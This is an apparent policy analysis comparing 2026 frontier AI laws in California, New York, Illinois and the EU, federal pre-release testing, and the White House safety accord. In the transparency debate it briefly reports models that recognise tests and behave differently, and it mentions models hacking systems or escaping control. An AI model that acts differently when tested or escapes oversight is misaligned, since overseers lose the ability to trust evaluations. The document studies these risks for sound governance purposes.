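SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds, tests models and chooses safeguards, and follow it;
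- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents.

New York's law imposes broadly similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The table compares both laws with the EU's rules.

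| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches |
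| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU's would be $600 million. A California court could add together fines for several violations, but embarrassment is probably the main deterrent there.

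Illinois's governor signed a third state law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It follows the California and New York laws in most respects but also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are the most important addition, because California and New York largely rely on developers to describe their own conduct. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, update them monthly on what has happened, and send quarterly summaries to directors and officers. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and that Anthropic compared the bill's requirements to testing that leading developers already did voluntarily.

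No authority appears to have announced a penalty under any of these laws by 6 December 2026, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

An earlier dispute shows that a company's own wording may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

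### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the general commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate. It kept a narrower commitment, roughly to delay development if Anthropic was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, Singhal (2026) notes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that the policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that models with some capacity for autonomy and deception will not carry out catastrophic sabotage.

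Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful developer paused while less careful rivals continued, the rivals would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped in 2023, when it expected its policy to encourage regulation.

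The argument about rivals is a free-rider argument, and a good reason for a law that binds every developer. It is a less convincing reason to drop the promise, since Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. The difficulty of testing is a stronger reason to rewrite the thresholds, though it could equally justify more caution when results are unclear. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. The reports give outsiders more information but do not commit the company to stopping.

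SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic changed its framework, but the law allows developers to drop earlier commitments. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and justify the changes. It can therefore comply with the law by revising a commitment before acting against it. Anthropic also published a marked-up copy showing every alteration, which the law does not require.

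The commitment may not even have been in the document that California could enforce. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under SB 53 and described its scaling policy as voluntary. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that the compliance document had gone through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that the three earlier versions were no longer on the website that hosts it. Readers therefore cannot check Anthropic's published list of changes against the earlier texts.

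The EU's code limited the revision more. As a signatory, Anthropic still may not proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, even if its voluntary policy would allow it. It can revise its criteria for acceptable risk, but must send the updated framework to the AI Office. If it withdrew from the code, the AI Act would still require it to reduce systemic risks.

### Evidence on quality and compliance

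Wang and colleagues, including the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, tested how well companies kept the White House pledges. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each of the 16 companies on evidence it had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

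These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it publicly, and some of the companies that scored zero on model weights did not mainly develop models. The study's more important finding is that nobody could tell which companies had kept their commitments, because the White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored what 12 companies promised in their frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Low scores are unsurprising, since nuclear power has had decades to develop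 these practices. But the low scores on risk tolerance matter for the law, because a regulator can't easily show that a developer exceeded a limit the developer never defined.

The evaluation predates Anthropic's 2026 revision and most of the period in which SB 53 has been in force. Zhu's more recent study traces 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Of the changes that affected what a commitment required, 64% were "silent" by a strict standard, meaning the company did not tell readers in its own account that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Companies did not mention about 30% of these changes even in general terms. Three-quarters of the changes to commitments weakened or removed them, and these were more often silent (70%) than changes that strengthened a commitment (52%).

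A language model did the first round of coding, and no human checked it independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. They also don't show that companies hid changes on purpose. Still, the study identifies a gap in SB 53 that would be easy to fix. The law requires a company to justify a revision but not to list what changed, so the company can explain a new framework in general terms without mentioning the promises it removed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list the changes.

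None of these studies shows whether developers follow their frameworks. Checking this would take access to internal records and models, which SB 53 does not require developers to give outsiders. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The same paper argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead the state in their reports, because the reports are a written record that could later be used against them. This is plausible for facts that are likely to become public, such as a serious accident, but less so for a judgement that a risk was acceptable.

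### Which parts met the conditions for hardening

Publishing a framework met most of the conditions identified in the earlier cases for a voluntary commitment to become law. Anyone can check whether a company has posted one on its website. Large developers were already publishing frameworks, and the California legislature gave this as a reason for SB 53. It found that leading developers had made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that reporting was inconsistent (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, a 2026 dataset of compliance rules). Anthropic endorsed the bill. California's attorney general could enforce it without a new regulator, and many of the main developers are based in the state.

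The missing condition was a galvanising event. California and New York both legislated before the hacks of July 2026, when the catastrophes they wanted to prevent were still hypothetical. The low cost to the industry may have made up for this, because legislators need less of a crisis to require what the largest companies already do.

A duty to stop, or to keep risk below a fixed level, met far fewer of the conditions for becoming law. Inspectors could not check compliance without an accepted way to measure the risk. Companies had made the promise but had never had to keep it at great expense, so their record did not show that they could afford to. The industry also resisted the bills that came closest to imposing such a duty. The law therefore came to require mainly the paperwork around the promise, which is useful but lets companies decide most of the content.

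Federal action could still undo the state laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order did not stop them, and Zhang and colleagues note that generally only Congress can override them.

### The dispute over transparency

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three state laws and concludes that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If the law holds each developer to its own framework, the developer can update its methods, and competitors and researchers can compare the results. Fixed standards might also favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

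Bailey calls transparency a starting point, which leaves room for legislators to go further. Londono (2026) comes closer to the view that they should stop at transparency. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, he favours light-touch federal regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) takes a middle position. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules, since acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. But it says the law should not be the last step, and calls for California to improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it hears about serious incidents. SB 53's failure to cover the first major hack supports the case for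 further steps, because a law meant to produce evidence should have captured such an event.

Singhal raises a more basic objection, which starts from the engineering principle that a system is safe if society tolerates its remaining risk. Frontier frameworks test whether a model stays within limits that its developer chose, so a developer can satisfy its framework while exposing the public to a risk it would reject. Laws that make frameworks compulsory don't change this. Singhal is right that developers decide which risks are acceptable, but the objection doesn't settle which risks legislators should accept. A state agency would have to make the same judgement with less technical knowledge, though it would be accountable to voters.

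Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that disclosure will keep working as models become more capable than the people overseeing them. Some models already recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so an honest developer could publish accurate but misleading test results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also report that this behaviour has made testing before release less reliable. Fixed standards have the same problem, because a model that recognised a legally required test could pass it and still be dangerous. The argument therefore better supports measures that do not depend on how a model behaves in tests, such as strong containment and the ability to shut the model down.

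### Whether disclosure will lead to fixed standards

California is considering much stricter rules. After the summer's hacks, Newsom ordered state agencies in September to study mandatory verification and emergency shutdown. Under the resulting recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than companies, would set baseline standards for AI developers. Independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The attorney general and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

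These are proposals, and Moses points out that no Californian law yet sets a standard that frontier models must meet before release. But Newsom's position has changed a great deal since he vetoed SB 1047. The hacks were the galvanising event that was missing in 2025. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opening and a moral duty to act if Congress does not.

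More governments will probably require independent audits before they set fixed limits on risk. Illinois already requires audits, and two of the largest developers supported its bill. An auditor can also check whether a company followed its framework without having to judge whether the framework was good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which auditors with access to confidential information would also assess developers against outside standards, which someone would have to write.

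A new California law, SB 813, lets the state approve organisations to verify AI systems. The criteria for choosing these organisations are due by 1 May 2027. Developers do not have to use them, but if someone sues over harm, a court can treat verification as relevant, though not conclusive. If most large developers seek verification for this reason, the criteria that verifiers apply to AI systems could become a common standard before any legislature makes them compulsory.

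Fixed requirements are most likely where inspectors can check them directly, such as security for model weights, monitoring of internal agents and a working shutdown procedure. Legislators are much less likely in the next few years to set a legal limit on how much help with biological weapons a model may give, or on the probability of losing control of it. Experts would first have to agree on how to measure these risks, and developers would have to show that they could meet the limit without abandoning their most valuable models. Another serious incident could persuade legislators to act before either happens, but they would largely have to guess where to set the limit.

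## The White House accord and federal pre-release testing

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the state laws on frontier AI. Instead, the federal government made two voluntary arrangements with developers in 2026. An executive order in June led to a scheme for testing models before release, and in September six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits.

### Executive Order 14409

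President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model";
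- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public launch. For example, a developer that planned to share a model with selected banks on 1 March 2027 could give the government access from 30 January and launch the model publicly later in the spring.

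The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic surveillance, decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency led the design of the framework. NIST was only consulted, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had more experience with such tests. By May the centre had reportedly completed dozens of evaluations, some of unreleased models (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

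The order's licensing clause only prevents officials from treating the section on frontier models as authority to create a licence. Officials who can restrict a model under some other law keep that power. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) describes the order too broadly, as explicitly forbidding mandatory licensing.

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. The article says that draft's signing ceremony was cancelled because of three last-minute interventions, including Trump's calls with Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm.

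Officials discussed the framework with companies at the White House on 4 August but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies review these models, and developers must limit their own employees' access to them during the review.

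Officials reportedly want to test models that are almost ready to launch. Testing at that stage covers something close to what people will use, but leaves little time to fix a serious problem. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. It would therefore not cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some American open-weight developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models because they look government-approved.

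### How far companies can refuse

A developer can decline a review without breaking any law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers don't participate. But the government has other ways to stop a release. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market. Anthropic worked with officials to strengthen security before making the models available again.

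Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely on 9 July, after the administration approved. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes these two episodes as "improvised regulation" by an administration that publicly opposed regulating AI.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". The centre is a left-leaning think tank that opposes Trump on most issues, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also describes the scheme as de facto licensing.

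The evidence clearly shows that the government can block a release. The evidence that officials punish companies for refusing a review is weaker, because they imposed the export controls almost two months before presenting the framework. The centre itself accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. The GPT-5.6 launch is better evidence of pressure, since OpenAI changed its plans on request just after officials forced a rival's products off the market. No developer appears to have publicly refused a review since August, so the consequences of refusing are still unknown.

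An informal licence can be worse for a company than a formal one, because it has no published criteria and no clear way to appeal. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) states that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, and relays reports that Zuckerberg wrote the draft.

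Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
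3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

This structure resembles how large companies check their financial accounts. It is a sensible response to the summer's hacks, in which some companies took weeks or months to notice what their models were doing. But the accord contains no capability thresholds and no promise to stop work on a dangerous model, so a company with excellent controls could still release a model that other experts would consider too risky.

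Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no way of enforcing it. Its text leaves open the possibility of a law: over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### What the December deadlines add

The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies and its AI task force had agreed on. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The first two columns below are based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

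| Deadline | Commitment | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whom to hire and what they may examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls to build, and by when |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How demanding the standards are |
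| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check the company's compliance | Whether the meeting happens on time |

The dates in the accord make it easier to check than the White House pledges of 2023, which had no such dates. In early January, reporters can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a deadline.

Some of the deadlines are easy to meet, however. Most of the signatories already had staff working on model safety, so a company could meet the first deadline by reorganising those staff. The order of the dates is also awkward, because an auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to check the company against until the end of January.

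The accord's largest gap concerns auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor could assess controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its report. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from accreditation rules that favour established firms, but the concern is reasonable. Credit-rating companies faced a similar conflict once they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated.

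The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments do not require companies to publish the results, and there is no penalty for missing a date or ignoring an auditor's findings. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a damning report the following autumn and show it only to its board.

Publishing audit findings would help most, because it would expose differences between auditors and let customers, insurers and legislators respond. Companies have good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as details of an unfixed security flaw, but they could still publish the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and a summary of the main problems.

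### Federal bills and state laws

Several proposals in Congress would replace voluntary measures with legal duties. Nolan describes the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put federal oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan objects to having the work "buried inside the national security apparatus". The Congressional Research Service lists two others: a 2025 civil rights bill that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing.

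Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a stricter plan on 7 October. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable standards for catastrophic risks, including loss of human control and agents that escape from secure test environments. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards, whereas the September accord lets a company release a model before its auditor has finished. The plan is only an outline, and NIST would have to decide how to measure risks that experts still cannot measure well.

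Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Vice President JD Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Democrats swept the midterm elections in November, so Johnson's position will probably matter less in the Congress that meets in January 2027. But Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

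Federal legislators have tried harder to remove state AI rules than to write their own. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill that December. In an executive order later that month, Trump told his advisers to draft legislation overriding state AI laws that conflict with his policy, so he is open to some federal AI legislation but objects to new duties for developers.

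Supporters of overriding state laws argue that developers need one set of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, says a federal framework must override state laws to avoid a costly and confusing patchwork. The argument is weaker in practice for now, because New York and Illinois based much of their laws on California's. A shared federal standard could still save developers work if more states write their own audit rules.

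The strongest objection to such a measure is that Congress might remove the state rules before an adequate replacement exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that when OpenAI proposed a federal framework in 2026, it explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure risk, set thresholds or establish organisations to assess models. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the federal agency that certifies aircraft.

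### Supporters and critics of the voluntary approach

Supporters think voluntary rules suit a technology that changes faster than legislators can act. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) says the accord is in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but acknowledges that important questions remain. The accord also quickly produced a national agreement on external audits, which Congress had not managed to do.

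Some critics think voluntary promises cannot change companies' incentives. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that reducing the risks will take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The accord does little about the race, since it doesn't require any signatory to slow down and doesn't bind companies that didn't sign.

Others object mainly to secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations opposed "secret, voluntary rules" when the White House withheld the testing framework in August. Classifying the hacking tests is easy to defend, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models to pass. It is less clear why the public should not know which kinds of model the framework covers or who reviews them.

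*Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight* (Clark) reports that some AI leaders have the opposite worry, that voluntary reviews will turn into stricter controls on release. The histories of the boiler code and automatic braking suggest that this could happen, though neither shows how likely it is.

### A step towards law or a substitute for it

In the bargaining model, a company accepts a voluntary measure if it costs no more than the expected cost of refusing. To use invented numbers, if a strict AI bill had a 60% chance of passing Congress and a veto would then stop it 80% of the time, its chance of becoming law would be 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. A company would then accept voluntary measures costing up to 12% as much as the law. The accord fits this prediction, since hiring an auditor costs much less than delaying a release until an audit is complete. But this is weak evidence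 of how much the companies feared a law. If Zuckerberg did write the draft, the accord may be modest because the companies had most of the bargaining power.

The model also assumes that a regulator whose offer is refused will ask for a law. Trump does not want one, so the threat of legislation comes mainly from Congress and the states, and he cannot promise that either will refrain from legislating. He can offer companies a better relationship with an administration that has already taken two models off the market. The threat of further removals does not depend on a vote in Congress, and may explain why a company would cooperate even if it thought a new law was very unlikely.

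While Trump is president, the accord will probably work mostly as a substitute for federal law. It could still make a later law easier to pass. If all six companies have auditors by January, a law requiring audits will cost them less, and they may want it to bind competitors that did not sign.

Simply meeting the deadlines would not settle the question, because companies would also need to keep their promises if they wanted to persuade legislators that no law was necessary. These events in 2027 would be more informative:

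| Event | Sign of a step towards law | Sign of a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Congress considers overriding state AI laws | The bill creates a federal duty to undergo audits | The bill leaves only the accord in their place |
| A congressional committee approves an audit bill | The White House supports it or stays neutral | The White House cites the accord in threatening a veto |
| The first audits finish | Companies publish the scope and main findings | Only company boards see the results |
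| Someone defines who is qualified to be an auditor | NIST or Congress writes the criteria | The signatories write their own |
| A signatory misses a deadline | The task force names the company and asks for legal powers | The task force quietly accepts a new date |
| A state proposes stricter rules | Signatories help write them | Signatories cite the accord as a reason to reject them |

A bill to override state laws would be the clearest test. If it removed Illinois's audit requirement and relied on the accord instead, a legal duty would become a voluntary commitment. If it required audits nationwide, the companies would have helped create a legal requirement, even if the bill also overrode several state laws.

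## Is the scope of frontier AI rules expanding?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois cover nearly the same risks as the first company frameworks. In 2026, legislators in four states proposed adding child protection, but none of those bills appears to have become law. Officials are more likely to find new uses for government testing and the reports developers file, because they can often change how they use information without asking a legislature.

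Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, covered catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. OpenAI's first framework followed three months later and tracked four risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, included the automation of AI research. None of the three contained a plan for protecting children who use chatbots.

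SB 53 covers three kinds of catastrophe: a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping control. All three resemble items on those early lists. The four risks in the EU's code also match OpenAI's original four fairly closely. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, one of those four, in April 2025, three months before the EU published its code, which covers harmful manipulation.

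### Child protection plans in four states

Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, identifies four 2026 bills that combined a plan for catastrophic risks with one for protecting children.

| Bill | Whom the child protection duties covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Frontier developers with $500 million in revenue and a chatbot with a million monthly users | Set aside in the House |
| Tennessee SB 2171 / HB 1898 | Providers of chatbots with $25 million in revenue and, after amendment, a million monthly users | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
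| Nebraska LB 1083 | Chatbot providers with $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users | Postponed indefinitely |
| Illinois SB 3261 | The same as in Nebraska | Still in committee in mid-May, while a bill without child protection became law |

California's SB 53 defines a framework as documented "technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) reused almost the same wording to define a child protection plan, but replaced catastrophic risks with "child safety risks". The bill would have required a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the plan.

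However, the harms were much smaller in scale than SB 53's catastrophes. Utah's bill defined a child safety risk as a foreseeable risk that a chatbot would treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or "severe emotional distress" if a human did it. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to stop eating could meet that definition.

Nebraska and Illinois would also have covered many more companies. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026), a company that built its product on another company's model could still have qualified as a large chatbot provider. The revenue threshold for these providers was a twentieth of the one for frontier developers.

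Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* presents the Utah bill as making companies keep their existing voluntary commitments. That is a fair description of the catastrophic-risk plan, but the child protection plan was mostly a new duty because the first frontier frameworks did not include one.

### The federal exemption for child safety

According to Mintz (2026), President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws suggested that child safety laws would be exempt. This gave state legislators a reason to combine child protection and catastrophic risk in one bill. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports that Andrew Doris, of the non-profit Secure AI Project, told a state council that Tennessee's bill qualified for the exemption. NetChoice, a technology trade group, replied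 that the bill's duties on catastrophic risk fell "well outside" it. NetChoice's reading is better, because a rule about biological weapons does not become a child safety rule when the same bill also requires a child protection plan.

In practice, the exemption gave little protection. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo, called the bill "unfixable". Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that the Utah House later set the bill aside without a final vote. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the memo had an effect.

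Tennessee's legislators cooperated more with the White House. Doris said it had reviewed their bill and that the Senate version included its feedback. Amendments limited the bill to larger companies and narrowed its definition of catastrophic risk. The House passed it 94–0 on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, and the bill died there.

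The Tennessee and Illinois bills were not function creep, because both had "Public Safety" and "Child Protection" in their titles and legislators could debate whether the two belonged together.

States have instead put child protection into separate chatbot laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026. California's governor signed one in September. It will require companies that let children use companion chatbots to assess risks before release, publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits, mostly from July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). In October, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features, such as claiming to have emotions when talking to children (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

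California's chatbot law resembles a frontier law because it uses company plans and outside checks. This is closer to what Koops calls a policy spillover, because legislators copied the method into another field without changing the frontier law's scope. Having a separate chatbot law also makes a merger of the two less likely, since a legislator worried about children can now amend that law instead of the frontier law.

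### How the enacted laws stayed narrow

Illinois provides the clearest comparison because its legislature had a broad bill before it but passed a narrow one. The broad bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It would also have required them to consider whether using a model for AI research could increase that risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law, contains neither provision.

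The enacted law also requires fewer incident reports than the broad bill, which would have made developers report any theft of a frontier model's weights. Illinois and California require a report only if the theft results in death or injury, so the state might not learn that a dangerous model had been stolen until someone was hurt.

All three states kept the same high computing and revenue thresholds for their main duties. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that they also exclude the same harms from catastrophic risk. For example, a developer is not responsible under these laws for a model that repeats publicly available information or for lawful activity by the federal government.

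California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, was broader than SB 53. It would have covered other grave harms of comparable severity to those it listed, and it would have required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. SB 53 has no such catch-all and places no duties on cloud companies.

The laws could still expand to more developers without a vote, because their thresholds are fixed while computing gets cheaper and the industry grows. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue that doubled its revenue every year would pass the $500 million threshold in the third year. California's technology department will review who counts as a frontier developer every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Nebraska's bill would have let the attorney general change the thresholds by regulation.

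Covering new companies because their models have become dangerous would update the rules without changing their purpose. The same is true of adding AI research, which Google DeepMind's framework already tracked in 2024. Adding child protection does change the purpose, because it covers another kind of harm even if the models have not changed.

### From safety testing to security testing

The American and British governments announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to study and test advanced models. In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and both narrowed and expanded its scope. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus and added a team that works with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

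The US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as part of a federal shift from AI safety to AI security. The shift was partly a change in emphasis, because the old institute had led a task force on AI and national security since November 2024. But the centre also began comparing foreign models with American ones, which can serve trade policy as much as safety. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that covered their security, their cost and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

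Executive Order 14409 then gave the NSA, which protects government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, a leading role in pre-release testing. If a test shows that a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government could warn the companies that maintain the software. It could also use the flaws, or the model, for spying.

The new testing framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it limits how agencies use the results. There is no public evidence that any agency has used them for spying, purchasing or export controls.

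The British change was not function creep in Koops's sense, because ministers announced it and explained why. The American reorganisation was public too. But any later use of classified results would be much harder to debate, since few people would know about it.

### Where safety reports can end up

Anyone can use what developers publish. A government buyer can compare companies' frameworks, and a plaintiff can cite their public assurances in court, as California has done in its suit against OpenAI.

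Reports that developers file with a state have more protection. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, exempts three kinds of documents from public-records requests: incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and employees' reports. Only staff with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use. New York has a similar exemption for incident reports and internal-use assessments, and Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports.

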